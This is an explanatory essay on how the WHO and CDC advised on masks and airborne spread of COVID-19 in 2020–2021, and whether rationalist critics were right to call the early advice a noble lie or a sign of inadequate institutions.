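# Early COVID-19 mask advice from the WHO and the CDC, and the rationalist case that it showed institutional failure

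## What did the WHO and the CDC say about masks and airborne spread?

In early 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told healthy people they did not need masks in daily life. The CDC changed its advice in April and the WHO in June, but the WHO did not use the word "airborne" for the way COVID-19 ordinarily spreads until the end of 2021. The critics included the rationalists, a loose community around the forum LessWrong and blogs such as Slate Star Codex (later Astral Codex Ten), much influenced by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They took the episode as evidence about how much to trust official experts, though they disagreed about what had gone wrong. Much of that argument depends on exactly what the agencies claimed, and when.

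### Masks, droplets and aerosols

Surgical masks, which the WHO calls medical masks, are flat or pleated and fit loosely enough for air to leak around the edges. Respirators, such as the American N95 or the European FFP2, seal against the face and filter much finer particles. Cloth masks also fit loosely, and their quality depends on the fabric. The WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) gives filtration figures for all three. An N95 must stop at least 95% of the salt particles in its test, which are about 0.075 micrometres across (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). The surgical mask test uses droplets of 3 micrometres, about forty times as wide, and only a section of the material, so its result excludes leaks at the edges. Measured filtration for cloth ranged from 0.7% to 60%.

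People wear masks for source control, which means keeping an infected wearer from infecting others, and for wearer protection, which means keeping a healthy wearer from catching the disease. Two CDC physicians, Brooks and Butler, wrote in *Effectiveness of Mask Wearing to Control Community Spread of SARS-CoV-2* (2021) that cloth masks protect the wearer less than they protect other people. So even if a mask will not protect you, it may still protect the person next to you. That possibility matters much more if people can be infected without knowing it.

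The WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a scientific brief of 29 March, divided infectious particles at a diameter of about 5 micrometres. Larger particles were respiratory droplets, which infect people within about a metre. Smaller ones were "droplet nuclei", more often called aerosols, which can stay in the air for long periods and infect people further away. The brief used "airborne transmission" only for infection by the smaller particles, which excluded infection by droplets coughed through the air into the face of someone at arm's length.

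Brooks and Butler classified the particles differently. They wrote that most of the particles an infected person breathes out are smaller than 10 micrometres, often called aerosols, and that these can build up in a badly ventilated room until there are enough to infect someone. Readers who apply one definition to a text that uses the other will misread it, and the general public probably hadn't heard of either definition in 2020.

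### The advice on masks, January to June 2020

The WHO published its first mask guidance for the outbreak on 29 January 2020, under the misprinted title *Advice on the use of masks the community, during home care*. It said a medical mask was "not required" for people without respiratory symptoms, since "no evidence is available on its usefulness to protect non-sick persons". It did not say that masks fail to protect healthy people, and it acknowledged that people in some countries might wear them by local custom. The drawbacks it listed were needless cost, pressure on supplies, and a false sense of security that might lead people to neglect washing their hands.

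The same guidance recommended masks for many people. Anyone with a fever, cough and difficulty breathing was to wear one and seek care. Relatives looking after a suspected case at home were to wear one when in the same room, and health workers were to wear one when attending to patients. For procedures that produce aerosols, such as putting a breathing tube down a patient's throat, health workers were to use a respirator. The WHO was categorical only about cloth masks, which it did not recommend "under any circumstance".

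The CDC's advice was similar. In its *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*, last reviewed on 8 February 2020, it wrote that it "does not recommend" that healthy people wear facemasks to protect themselves from respiratory viruses, including the new one. It said that people who had been exposed and had symptoms should wear one to protect others, and that masks were "crucial" for health workers and home carers. The advice to people with symptoms was source control, though the CDC did not use that term. The CDC did not discuss people who were infected but felt well, so its advice to healthy people concerned only protecting the wearer.

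The CDC advised against routine use of respirators in the community because, it said, respiratory viruses mostly spread between close contacts, within six feet. It recommended everyday measures such as avoiding sick people and covering coughs. It did not say that respirators don't work, and a few lines later it wrote that N95s can filter out all types of particles, "including bacteria and viruses".

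Officials speaking to the public went further than these pages. On 29 February Jerome Adams, the US Surgeon General, wrote on Twitter, "Seriously people- STOP BUYING MASKS!" The tweet, which 10News (2020) reproduced in full, said that masks "are NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus", but that if health workers could not get them, the workers and their communities were at risk. "Not effective" is a stronger claim than "No evidence is available", and neither the WHO's January guidance nor the CDC's February page had made it. Adams was writing about catching the virus, however, and did not address whether a mask stops the wearer from passing it on.

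The best-known version of this advice came from Anthony Fauci, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and did not work for the CDC. In a television interview that CBS News' *March 2020* (2020) reported on 8 March, he said, "There's no reason to be walking around with a mask." The longer transcript in FactCheck.org's *Outdated Fauci Video on Face Masks Shared Out of Context* (2020) is more mixed. Fauci first said that masks matter for infected people, to keep them from infecting others. He said that a mask "might even block a droplet" but did not give "the perfect protection that people think that it is", and that wearers kept fiddling with it and touching their faces. Of countries where most people wore masks, he said, "I'm not against it. If you want to do it, that's fine." When the interviewer asked about a shortage, Fauci agreed that this was the point.

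Fauci made a weaker claim than Adams had. He said masks gave some protection, though less than people thought, and he didn't object to anyone wearing one anyway. But he made most of these qualifications after saying flatly that people in the United States "should not be walking around with masks". When one Facebook page shared the clip that May, its caption quoted only his line that there was no reason to walk around with a mask.

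The CDC changed its advice on 3 April. Its *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* advised people to cover their faces in public places where keeping apart was difficult, such as grocery stores and pharmacies, especially where the virus was spreading in the community. The CDC said it was responding to new evidence about who transmits the virus. Recent studies had shown, it wrote, that "a significant portion of individuals with coronavirus lack symptoms", and that people who later fall ill can infect others beforehand. It listed seven studies, including reports from Germany, Singapore and a nursing facility in Washington State. Two had come out within the previous week, on 27 March and 1 April, and the other five were older.

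The CDC's 3 April advice was less of a reversal than its reputation suggests. The CDC called masks a voluntary measure, additional to keeping six feet apart. It recommended only cloth masks and told the public to keep leaving surgical masks and N95s for health workers. The aim was to stop people who "may have the virus and do not know it" from passing it on. The CDC did not write that a mask protects a healthy wearer, so it did not retract its February sentence on that question. But it did reverse its practical instruction, because it now advised people who felt well to wear a mask when they went to buy groceries.

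The WHO moved more slowly. The mask guidance it reissued on 19 March still gave the route of infection as "either via respiratory droplets or contact". On 6 April, three days after the American change, it revised the guidance again but kept its main point that the evidence did not support wide use of masks by healthy people in the community. However, it now offered considerations for governments that were thinking of recommending masks, and it replaced its blanket rejection of cloth masks with the view that there was no evidence to recommend for or against them in public settings.

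On 5 June, the WHO changed its advice to say that where the virus was spreading in the community, "governments should encourage the general public to wear masks in specific situations and settings". For most people, it recommended fabric masks to keep wearers from infecting others in shops, at work, on public transport, in schools and places of worship, and in crowded housing such as refugee camps. It recommended that people aged 60 or over and people with conditions such as diabetes or heart disease wear medical masks to protect themselves where they could not keep their distance.

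The WHO's advice had changed much more than its judgement of the evidence. It wrote that widespread masking of healthy people was "not yet supported by high quality or direct scientific evidence", and its long list of possible harms still included a false sense of security. It also still held that most transmission came from people with symptoms. To support the change, it cited studies of transmission by people without symptoms, observational evidence from countries where the public already wore masks, people's values and preferences, and the difficulty of keeping physical distance in many places. These transmission studies were small. In one from China, 9 of 63 people who never developed symptoms had infected someone else.

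The WHO reported a lack of direct evidence in both January and June. In January it gave this as its reason for saying that healthy people did not need masks. By June it thought that weaker evidence was enough to recommend them.

### Airborne spread, 2020 to 2024

On 28 March 2020 the WHO (2020) posted on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." In the attached picture, it said that the virus travels mainly in droplets that are "too heavy to hang in the air" and quickly fall on floors or surfaces. It advised people to keep a metre away from others, disinfect surfaces and wash their hands. It also said that people could catch the virus by breathing it in within a metre of someone who had it, which seems inconsistent with the headline.

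The WHO was more careful in the scientific brief it reissued the next day. It said airborne transmission "may be possible" during certain medical procedures, and it reviewed the evidence for wider airborne spread. An analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported any. A laboratory experiment had found virus in aerosols for up to three hours, but the WHO said the high-powered machine used to make them did not resemble a human cough. Some teams had sampled the air around patients and found no viral genetic material. The WHO called for further studies and promised to update the brief. This evidence supports saying that airborne spread had not been shown outside certain procedures, which is a much weaker claim than the one labelled "FACT".

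Inside hospitals, the CDC was already more cautious than the WHO. According to the same brief, the CDC, like its European counterpart, recommended airborne precautions for any care of COVID-19 patients, though it accepted surgical masks when respirators ran short. The WHO recommended those precautions only for the procedures on its list.

In July 2020, a group of 239 scientists from 32 countries publicly appealed to the health authorities. Lidia Morawska, an air-quality researcher at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), led the appeal, and the signatories included virologists, aerosol physicists and building engineers. According to QUT's *We ignore COVID-19 airborne spread indoors at our peril* (2020), their letter asked the authorities to recognise airborne transmission and act against it, because people exhale virus just by breathing and talking. *Clinical Infectious Diseases* published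 the letter on 6 July. The next day, Benedetta Allegranzi of the WHO responded at a news conference, "We acknowledge that there is emerging evidence in this field" (quoted in Science News' *What you need to know about the airborne transmission of COVID-19*).

The WHO published the revised brief, *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020), on 9 July. After discussing outbreaks at a choir practice, in restaurants and in fitness classes, the WHO now accepted that short-range aerosol transmission in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out". But it said that droplets and contaminated surfaces could also explain these outbreaks, and concluded that spread by aerosols from ordinary breathing and talking "has not been demonstrated". It changed its practical advice slightly, telling people to avoid crowded indoor gatherings and ventilate closed spaces well.

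In that brief, the WHO also wrote that no specific reports had directly demonstrated infection from contaminated surfaces. Yet it classed surfaces as "a likely mode of transmission", because investigators kept finding virus on them and because other respiratory viruses spread that way. Airborne spread also lacked direct proof, but the WHO said only that this route could not be ruled out.

After that, the WHO changed its wording in steps, mostly on a question-and-answer page on its website. *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a dated series of the WHO's statements, includes a version that lists nightclubs, offices and places of worship among the places of concern. The larger change came on 30 April 2021, when the WHO wrote that a person can be infected by inhaling aerosols or droplets, and mentioned for the first time that aerosols can stay suspended or travel further than a short distance.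 In *‘A welcome step’*, the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP) welcomed this as formal recognition that the virus is airborne. That was fair in substance, but the WHO had still not called the virus airborne.

The WHO did so on 23 December 2021. The new text of its *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2021) page describes infection by particles that "pass through the air" and are inhaled at short range, and gives "short-range airborne transmission" as one of the names for this. In *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne*, the journalist Lewis (2022) noted that the WHO had edited the page quietly and now also wrote of "long-range airborne transmission" in crowded or poorly ventilated rooms. The edit came almost 21 months after the March 2020 post. The WHO was still using the short-range wording in 2023.

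In April 2024 the WHO published a report on terminology after a long consultation with scientists and other health agencies, including the CDC. The WHO dropped the 5-micrometre cutoff and now calls the particles that an infected person breathes or coughs out "infectious respiratory particles", whatever their size. Inhaling them at short or long range is airborne transmission, while their landing directly on the mouth, nose or eyes is "direct deposition". In its "NOT airborne" post, the WHO had warned about breathing in the virus within a metre of an infected person, which is airborne transmission under the new definition.

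## Was the early advice against masks a noble lie?

A noble lie is a falsehood that people in authority tell for what they take to be the public good. The mask advice was accused of being one on LessWrong in the first week of March 2020, a month before the CDC changed course. In *Credibility of the CDC on SARS-CoV-2*, Elizabeth van Nostrand and Jim Babcock (2020) listed CDC statements that they considered misleading, on subjects from parcels to quarantine. On masks, they wrote that the press was telling healthy people masks were useless, and that this was probably wrong. Their "best guess" was that the CDC wanted to save masks for health workers before a shortage. They allowed that this might be the right way to allocate masks: "I can't prove the lie wasn't justified for the greater good." But they argued that if an agency will put "getting the outcome it wants" ahead of the literal truth,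 people should discount what it tells them.

Van Nostrand and Babcock had no document showing the CDC's motive, but they thought they saw a pattern. On 29 February the CDC had stated that people of Asian descent were no more likely than other Americans to get COVID-19. They thought this was false, since Chinese Americans were more likely to have been to China or to know someone who had, and they supposed that the CDC was trying to prevent racist attacks. But they also noted that another CDC page gave the accurate version, which applied only to people who had not recently travelled or met someone with a confirmed case. So the statement looks more like an omitted qualification than an invented fact.

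Zeynep Tufekci, an information scientist at the University of North Carolina, brought the argument to a much larger audience in the New York Times on 17 March. According to her department's summary, *Zeynep Tufekci* (UNC School of Information and Library Science), she argued that contradictory messages made people distrust the authorities and may even have fuelled hoarding. She said officials should have told the "full painful truth" and asked hoarders to give masks to local medical workers. A LessWrong post named after her headline, *Why Telling People They Don't Need Masks Backfired* (2020), called her argument plausible but objected that she had given no evidence that the message had backfired.

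A later study fits Tufekci's prediction. In *Crisis Messaging Journeys*, Ammari (2025) studied 275,124 tweets about the CDC from January 2020 to January 2022 and found that archived "receipts" of its earlier statements contributed to later disputes over whether to trust it. But people who tweet about the CDC are not a representative sample of the public, and the study can't establish whether candour in February would have gone better.

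### The evidence that the shortage drove the advice

The most quoted evidence comes from the surgeon general, Jerome Adams. On 29 February he tweeted that masks were not effective for the public and that health workers would be in danger without them. He repeated the first claim in a CBS interview, saying "Masks do not work for the general public," as HuffPost reported. The Root's *Surgeon General Jerome Adams Explains Government's Reversal on Wearing Face Masks* dates the interview to 8 March.

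The early advice held that masks didn't work for the public but that nurses needed them. These claims are not strictly contradictory, because nurses have training and meet many more infected people, but those differences only weakly support the advice. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reviewed the research in *Face Masks*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex on 23 March 2020. He cited a Californian study in which 65% of health workers wore their respirators incorrectly, compared with 76% of the general public. He also pointed out that a higher risk of infection affects how much a mask helps, but not whether it helps.

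Anthony Fauci's later remarks seemed to many people like a confession. In June 2020, he explained the early advice by saying that N95s and surgical masks "were in very short supply" and that health workers had to come first, according to The Hill's *Fauci: why the public wasn't told to wear masks when the coronavirus pandemic began*. In the same interview he said, "So masks work." A few weeks later he told NPR that the early mixed message was "well meant to allow masks to be available for health workers" but had been "detrimental", according to WNYC's *Fauci: Mixed Messaging On Masks Set U.S. Public Health Response Back* (2020). In his 2024 memoir, Fauci recalled a fear "that there would be a stampede" for masks, as quoted in Miller's attack on the book, *Anthony Fauci's New Covid Book Is Even Worse Than Expected*.

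Commentators outside the rationalist community took the advice to be dishonest. Gizmodo Australia asked what would have happened if Fauci had been honest in February. The journalist Matthew Yglesias wrote in Slow Boring's *The masks and the experts* that the authorities "seem to have been deliberately misleading people about masks".

Fauci gave congressional investigators a fuller account on 9 January 2024. The House Oversight Committee's *Fauci Part 2 Transcript* (2024) records three reasons he gave for opposing universal masking at first. Masks were or would soon be in short supply, there was no good evidence that they worked outside hospitals, and officials "did not fully appreciate" how many of the people spreading the virus had no symptoms. "But I didn't flip-flop," he said, because all three had changed. The second and third reasons are about what was true, while the first is about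 how people would react to what they were told. Someone told in March 2020 that there was "no reason" to wear a mask could not tell how much that advice rested on each.

Still, officials did not hide the mask shortage. Adams mentioned it in his tweet, and Fauci agreed when his CBS interviewer raised it in March. This is evidence against a noble lie, because people who tell one don't usually reveal their motive at the same time.

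### The advice was older than the shortage

Alexander had suspected the CDC of lying to protect hospital supplies. In his review he asked whether it had been deliberately deceptive and answered, "No, and I owe them an apology here." He reasoned that experts can't have made up the advice because of the shortage, since they were already giving it years earlier. The CDC's website had given similar advice during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In 2015, when South Koreans were wearing masks against MERS, another coronavirus disease, NPR told its audience that masks were unlikely to do much for the average person on the street, and quoted a Johns Hopkins specialist who said there were no good studies of masks in the community.

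Fauci's private correspondence supports Alexander. On 5 February 2020 Sylvia Burwell, who had been health secretary under President Obama, asked him about masks before a trip. *A social media post using old Fauci email falsely claims that Fauci ‘lied’* (Kertscher, 2021) reprinted his reply. He wrote that masks are "really for infected people", that the drugstore kind is "not really effective in keeping out virus", and that it might give "some slight benefit" against large droplets. He advised her not to wear one and did not mention supplies.

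He was saying much the same in public that week. According to PolitiFact's dated list, he said on 31 January that shop-bought masks "don't keep the virus out", and on 2 February that a mask "may be better than no mask". He had no obvious reason to mislead a former health secretary in private about her own safety. But the email only shows what he thought in early February, not a month later.

Even Tufekci had given similar advice. UnHerd (2024), in an article hostile to her, quoted a piece she wrote for Scientific American that February: "Don't worry if you cannot find masks." She recommended frequent handwashing for people outside health care. Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, two Princeton political scientists, also treat doubt about masks as the normal view of the time. According to Undark's *Did Scientists and the Media Get Covid All Wrong?* (2025), their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025) argues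 that many pandemic policies lacked evidence. The Claremont Review of Books reports that they cite a Washington Post headline from early April 2020, which called masks useless in the 1918 flu, as an echo of "the pre-Covid conventional wisdom". They do use the phrase "noble lies", but a summary of the book on Kris Yotam's wiki, *In Covid's Wake*, applies it to experts' case for later restrictions. If Macedo and Lee are right, officials were closer to the evidence in February than in April.

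I think the age of the policy refutes the simplest version of the charge, that officials who believed in masks invented a doubt about them. But it proves less than Alexander's apology suggests. He could not find any document in which the CDC gave its reasons, so he could show that the policy was old but not why the CDC had adopted it. A shortage can also keep an old policy in place after the case for it has weakened. And Adams went further than the old policy of not recommending masks when he told people, in capital letters, to stop buying them.

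### What the mask trials could and couldn't show

The experts' doubts had a real basis. Conversable Economist's *Revisiting March 2020* quotes the epidemiologist Eleanor Murray, who wrote later in 2020 that research on masks for the general public was "extremely limited and showed mixed results". In one household trial, families who used masks and hand sanitiser had about 20% less influenza than families who used sanitiser alone. Several trials of masks alone found no reduction. Epidemiologists also worried about mask supply and about risk compensation, in which people who feel protected take more risks.

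Alexander looked at nine household trials. After a doctor diagnosed someone with flu, researchers asked some families to wear masks and left others alone, then counted how many relatives fell ill. None of the trials found a benefit by intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as assigned, whether or not people followed instructions. But only about a fifth of the people asked to wear masks did so at all consistently. It was a lot to ask, since a couple sharing a bed would have had to wear them all night.

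A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 10% of people without masks catch flu from a sick relative, and that a mask halves the risk for anyone who wears it. If everyone in the mask group wears one, 5% of them fall ill, and a trial needs about 430 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only a fifth wear one, the masks protect their wearers just as well, but the group's infection rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% takes roughly 13,500 people per group, and a trial with 430 per group would miss it more than 90% of the time.

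The alternative is per-protocol analysis, which counts only the people who followed the researchers' instructions. Three of the nine trials included one, and all three found that masks helped. But people who keep a mask on for days probably also wash their hands more, so the comparison is no longer a fair test of masks.

Alexander's other evidence had similar weaknesses but mostly pointed the same way. In a Hanoi hospital during the SARS outbreak, three of the four workers who fell ill had worn no mask, compared with one of the 26 who stayed well. On a flight from New York to China during the swine flu pandemic, none of the nine infected passengers had worn a mask, while among the 32 healthy passengers researchers traced, 47% had. In laboratory tests, surgical masks let through 10 to 50% of particles and respirators 1 to 5%. He concluded that a mask would most likely help in a crowded place,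 but asked readers not to buy any while hospitals were short of them.

Whether the household trials justified the official advice depends on whether the question is about recommending masks or wearing them. Intention-to-treat analysis measures what happens when people are told to wear masks, so it is quite a good guide for an agency deciding whether to tell them to, but a poor one for a person deciding whether to wear one on a crowded train. Officials answered the first question, and the public took their answers to be about the second. Yglesias found an example in a CDC study where masks were described as "ineffective for controlling seasonal respiratory disease", and the explanation further down was that few people in the households had kept them on.

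Weak evidence for masks also can't explain why officials discouraged them. A Cato Institute critique argued that masks were so cheap, and their possible benefit so large, that the science justified neutrality at most, and that officials went further because they feared shortages. Risk compensation and face-touching were reasons to discourage masks that had nothing to do with supply, so the critique goes too far in dismissing the scientific reasons. But officials had little evidence for those harms either, and they held claims of harm to a lower standard than claims of benefit.

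Nearly all of this concerns whether masks protect the wearer. On source control, Alexander thought the two sides already agreed that surgical masks stop sick people from infecting others, that many sick people don't know they are sick, and that everyone would therefore wear a surgical mask if supplies were unlimited. If that was a fair account of expert opinion on 23 March, the shortage was by then the main obstacle to recommending surgical masks for everyone, whether or not it had been in January.

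### Would candour have emptied the hospitals?

David Manheim, who had written about influenza pandemics in his dissertation, defended the CDC in the comments on van Nostrand and Babcock's post. He argued that if the CDC announced that disposable masks slightly reduce your risk of infection, people would buy them all, hospitals would run out, staff would fall ill, and more patients would die. The CDC's job, he said, was to reduce disease across the whole population, and readers should not expect it to publish every true and nuanced statement about what might help them personally. One reply was that "credibility" in the post's title meant only whether the CDC's statements were good information for the person reading them.

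In defending the CDC, Alexander denied that it had shaded the truth to protect supplies, while Manheim more or less accepted that it had and said it was right to. Manheim's view of the facts was therefore close to that of the post, which had also allowed that the lie might be justified.

The best reply to him is that cloth masks removed the dilemma. If people had made masks at home, hospitals would not have lost any supplies. A commenter on Alexander's review made this point in March, and the CDC took this course on 3 April. Yglesias, who had heard about cloth masks from friends in Asia, thought officials misled people because they "lacked the creativity" to think of them. That isn't quite right, at least for the WHO, which had considered cloth masks in January and rejected them. Adams had considered them too. According to Snopes' *Did the US Surgeon General Recommend the Public Not Wear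 Masks?*, he said at the end of March that the advice on cotton masks might change but that the data did not yet support a change. Still, an agency that expected a shortage had a strong reason to find out quickly whether cloth masks were good enough.

Manheim changed his mind on much of this by June. In *A Personal (Interim) COVID-19 Postmortem* (2020), he admitted to "starting out dismissive about masks" and wrote that people should have begun wearing homemade ones in public much earlier. He had thought that talk of masks would distract from handwashing, but now wrote, "I was wrong, and others here were correct." He also withdrew his defence of the CDC's overall response and apologised for asking the site's administrators to take the LessWrong post down.

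Manheim still held that medical masks were scarce and hospitals needed them, but he no longer concluded that officials should have played down masks in general. He still considered buying up medical masks in February and March "defecting", a term from game theory for taking a private gain at the group's expense. Some rationalists had argued that hoarding helps, because high demand leads manufacturers to make more. Manheim answered that Chinese and other Asian factories had already increased production massively by mid-January, and that extra orders in February did not seem to have sped anything up.

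### Lying, misleading and overstating

The officials who advised against masks did not all commit the same fault. One possible fault is lying, which means asserting something you believe to be false. Another is misleading people with true statements, by stressing some facts and passing quickly over others. A third is reporting that something is unproven as though it had been shown to be ineffective, which a person can do sincerely.

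The charge of lying is hardest to support against the CDC. One rationalist defence of the officials is that "CDC does not recommend" masks for healthy people describes the CDC's policy and makes no claim about masks. That is true, but most readers will assume that an agency advises against a precaution because it doesn't work. The CDC let them assume this, so the fair charge is that it misled them by omission. Van Nostrand later moved some way towards this view. Looking back at the post, she classed masks as a case where the CDC "made a guess with insufficient information", although she still believed that something other than science had motivated the guess.

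The WHO's fault in January was overstatement. It said there was no evidence, when the evidence was poor and conflicting. It openly listed a worry about supplies among its reasons, so it had no need to conceal one.

Fauci misled people through what he chose to emphasise. The same defence notes that his words on CBS in March implied a benefit above zero and below 100%. Most listeners would have concluded that masks had no benefit, and he did little to correct them. On 19 February he told USA Today that there was "absolutely no reason whatsoever to wear a mask" in the United States. He may have meant that few people there had the virus yet, but it was a poor way to express uncertainty. His email to Burwell is good evidence that he sincerely doubted masks, and his later interviews are good evidence that mask supplies affected what he chose to stress.

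The defence from exact wording fails for Adams, because his tweet flatly asserted that masks do not protect the public, which nobody had shown. *Reflections and Revisionism* (2026), a Michigan Law Review essay that is mostly critical of Macedo and Lee, counts his and Fauci's statements discouraging masks among the "clear errors" of early 2020. Adams eventually agreed. In July 2020 he was still defending the reversal by saying "When we learn better, we do better", as Axios' *Surgeon general defends reversal on face mask policy* (2020) reported. A year later, in The Hill's *Former surgeon general says CDC guidance on masks ‘premature’ and ‘wrong’* (2021), he said that he and Fauci had "wrongly advised against masks", and that he had thought it "the best call at the time". That last phrase could describe an honest mistake about masks or a deliberate decision to protect supplies. To call the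 advice a lie, you would need evidence of what he privately believed in February, like the Burwell email for Fauci.

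## Do inadequate institutions explain the advice?

If officials mostly believed their own advice, that still leaves unexplained why capable people at well-funded agencies believed it, and why the WHO took so long to change its mind about airborne transmission. Many rationalists already had a general answer from Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He uses the term "civilizational inadequacy" for a society's failure to take available steps that would do great good, because of how its institutions and incentives are arranged. This can happen even when the people involved are neither stupid nor wicked.

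### What Yudkowsky means by inadequacy

Yudkowsky starts from financial markets. A share price is efficient, relative to you, if you can't predict which way it will move on average. House prices are often less efficient, and you may be able to tell that houses in a boom town are overpriced. But you can't bet against a house as you can a share, so you can't profit from knowing this. He calls such a market inexploitable.

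In Yudkowsky's terms, a medical system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if it has already taken every obvious opportunity to save lives that cheaply. A system can be both inadequate and inexploitable if an obvious opportunity remains but nobody who could take it would gain from doing so.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a toy model of academic research. Suppose researchers will take on any project that earns two citations per day of work, and funders will back any project that brings them enough prestige per dollar. Then no one studies a cheap treatment that would save many lives but earn neither citations nor prestige. One altruistic researcher can't fix this, because they still need a funder. If the funders cared about lives, one altruistic researcher would be enough to fix it, and Yudkowsky calls that kind of inadequacy fragile.

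He sorts the causes of failure into three groups: decision-makers who don't benefit from doing the right thing, asymmetric information (someone knows what the decision-maker needs to know but can't credibly pass it on), and bad Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone is making their best choice given what everyone else is doing. It is bad if everyone would be better off switching together but nobody gains by switching first. An inadequate equilibrium is a stable state of this kind.

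The book's main example is intravenous food for babies who can't digest normally. American hospitals used soybean oil as the fat. In one trial, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil. For years only one American hospital offered the fish oil formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal.

### How well the mask advice fits

A CDC official who recommended masks in February 2020 would have been blamed if hospitals had then run out. If the official had left the old advice in place and more people had caught the virus on trains, nobody could have traced those infections to the decision. So the incentives probably favoured leaving the advice alone. But this only partly matches Yudkowsky's first cause, because officials and their families ride trains too, so they also stood to benefit from better advice. And if only Fauci's position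 had stopped him from recommending masks, his private email to Burwell should have differed from his public advice, but the two matched.

Asymmetric information describes the critics' situation better than it explains the agencies' mistake. Yudkowsky compares it to selling a used car: an honest seller can't prove the car is sound by saying so, because a dishonest seller would say the same thing. Tufekci had this problem, because she lacked what she called "the right Ph.D." when she told readers that the CDC and the WHO were wrong. Leland, in a profile for the University of North Carolina's alumni, reports that she expected it to end her career as a public writer. An agency that hears from hundreds of people who are sure it is wrong can't easily pick out the few who are right. But the critics had no private knowledge about masks. Alexander and the CDC could read the same trials, and in February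 nobody knew how many people were spreading the virus without symptoms.

The third cause fits experts' silence quite well. In a New York Times profile of Tufekci from August 2020, a medical journal editor named Rajkumar said that everybody should be wearing masks, but admitted, "I didn't have the guts to speak out". Tufekci said in an interview quoted in *Zeynep Tufekci on the pandemic and underlying social problems* (2021) that many of her friends, especially junior ones, could not speak up, while she had less to lose. A reporter told Alexander in 2021 that they couldn't publish a contrarian article without quoting a recognised expert, and that experts were wary of giving such quotes. Each expert is behaving sensibly by waiting for another to go first, but if they all wait, the public hears from none of them.

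Panic buying, which Manheim called "defecting", is also a bad Nash equilibrium, but under this framework it counts in the officials' favour, because telling people not to buy masks was a crude attempt to prevent it.

No bad equilibrium prevented the CDC from recommending homemade masks. It could change its advice without needing hospitals, manufacturers or other governments to act too, and it did so in April.

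### What Alexander and Mowshowitz proposed

In his March 2020 review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander first explained the advice by comparing medical statements to court verdicts, an explanation that had little to do with incentives. "Not guilty" can mean that the accused didn't do it, that the prosecution couldn't prove it, or that the police found the proof without a warrant. A verdict is the result of a procedure, and people who know the procedure don't mistake the verdict for a plain statement of fact.

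Alexander thought a century of fighting quacks had taught doctors to demand a great deal of proof, since dozens of studies supposedly show that homeopathy works and even more that telepathy does. When a treatment falls short of that standard, doctors call it "not effective", even if the evidence leans in its favour, as he thought it did for masks. He wasn't sure that this was the CDC's reasoning. He said it would be a weird way to manage a pandemic in which mistakes kill people, but he couldn't think of a better explanation.

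By 2021 he was thinking more about power. *WebMD, And The Tragedy Of Legible Expertise* (2021) begins with his small database of psychiatric information. Readers kept asking him to add a side effect or strengthen a warning. Each request was reasonable, but he feared that granting them all would make his site like WebMD, the huge medical website. Warfarin, a blood thinner, causes 40,000 emergency visits a year, and he challenged anyone to work out from WebMD's lists of side effects that it is more dangerous than aspirin. His own site could be franker because it was too small to be worth suing.

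Legible expertise is expertise that outsiders can recognise by office or credentials. The director of the CDC has it, unlike Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who wrote weekly reviews of the pandemic. Alexander argued that Mowshowitz only has to be right, while the director also has to keep power or lose the job to someone who is better at keeping it.

Alexander imagined Mowshowitz and the director reading the same papers on airborne spread. In this scenario, Mowshowitz says which way the evidence leans. The director hears from a senator whose local industries would suffer, and from a congressman who will have her removed if she gets another transmission route wrong. She also owes a favour to a dean at Stanford, where one of the opposing papers was written. So she announces that the evidence is not quite strong enough yet. Alexander gave no evidence that anything like this had happened.

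Alexander meant this partly as a defence. "I'm trying to excuse the CDC here," he wrote, and he thought the agency was handling the pressures of democratic government about as well as it could. He argued that if President Biden put Mowshowitz in charge, Mowshowitz would learn to play politics and lose his advantage, or offend people until Biden fired him, or cost Biden support that he needed for other things. Alexander also did not think that everyone should follow bloggers, because although he trusted Mowshowitz after knowing him for ten years, someone else would trust a friend who said the virus was fake.

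He also credited the experts with getting workplaces closed, which bloggers couldn't do. His household locked down two weeks before the official order, but most of its members' workplaces stayed open until the government closed them. The essay gives little support to abolishing the CDC, because he expected that the people most ruthless about gaining power would end up running whatever replaced the current system.

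Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in his review of 25 June 2020 that "our civilization is profoundly inadequate" and that "we have lost our ability to do things." He was writing about the summer surge in the United States, not the advice against masks, which the CDC had dropped almost three months earlier. Weekly positive tests in the South had just risen from about 76,000 to 107,000. He blamed people's exhaustion with lockdowns, and governments that could neither trace contacts nor bring restrictions back. He counted the growing agreement on masks as good news.

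Mowshowitz's diagnosis also differs from Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky describes sane people responding to bad incentives, whereas Mowshowitz thought that the people at the top no longer believed in a physical world "the way our grandparents did". It's hard to see how anyone would check this claim about how leaders think.

### Airborne spread as a test

The WHO took 21 months to call the virus airborne, and that delay is a better test of these explanations than the mask advice is. Historians and officials have since tried to account for it. It could have come from bad incentives, an old scientific mistake, or a high standard of proof.

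*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces the mistake to Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island. For centuries doctors had wrongly blamed bad air for diseases such as cholera and malaria. Chapin argued in a 1910 book that most infections pass by touch or by spray at close range, and he complained that he couldn't teach people to avoid contact while they still believed in infected air. He had no proof that air was harmless, but he treated the lack of evidence for airborne infection as a reason to discard the idea, and the ease of infection at close range as evidence that droplets carried the disease. But the fine particles people breathe out are also most concentrated close to them, so infection would be easier at close range under either theory.

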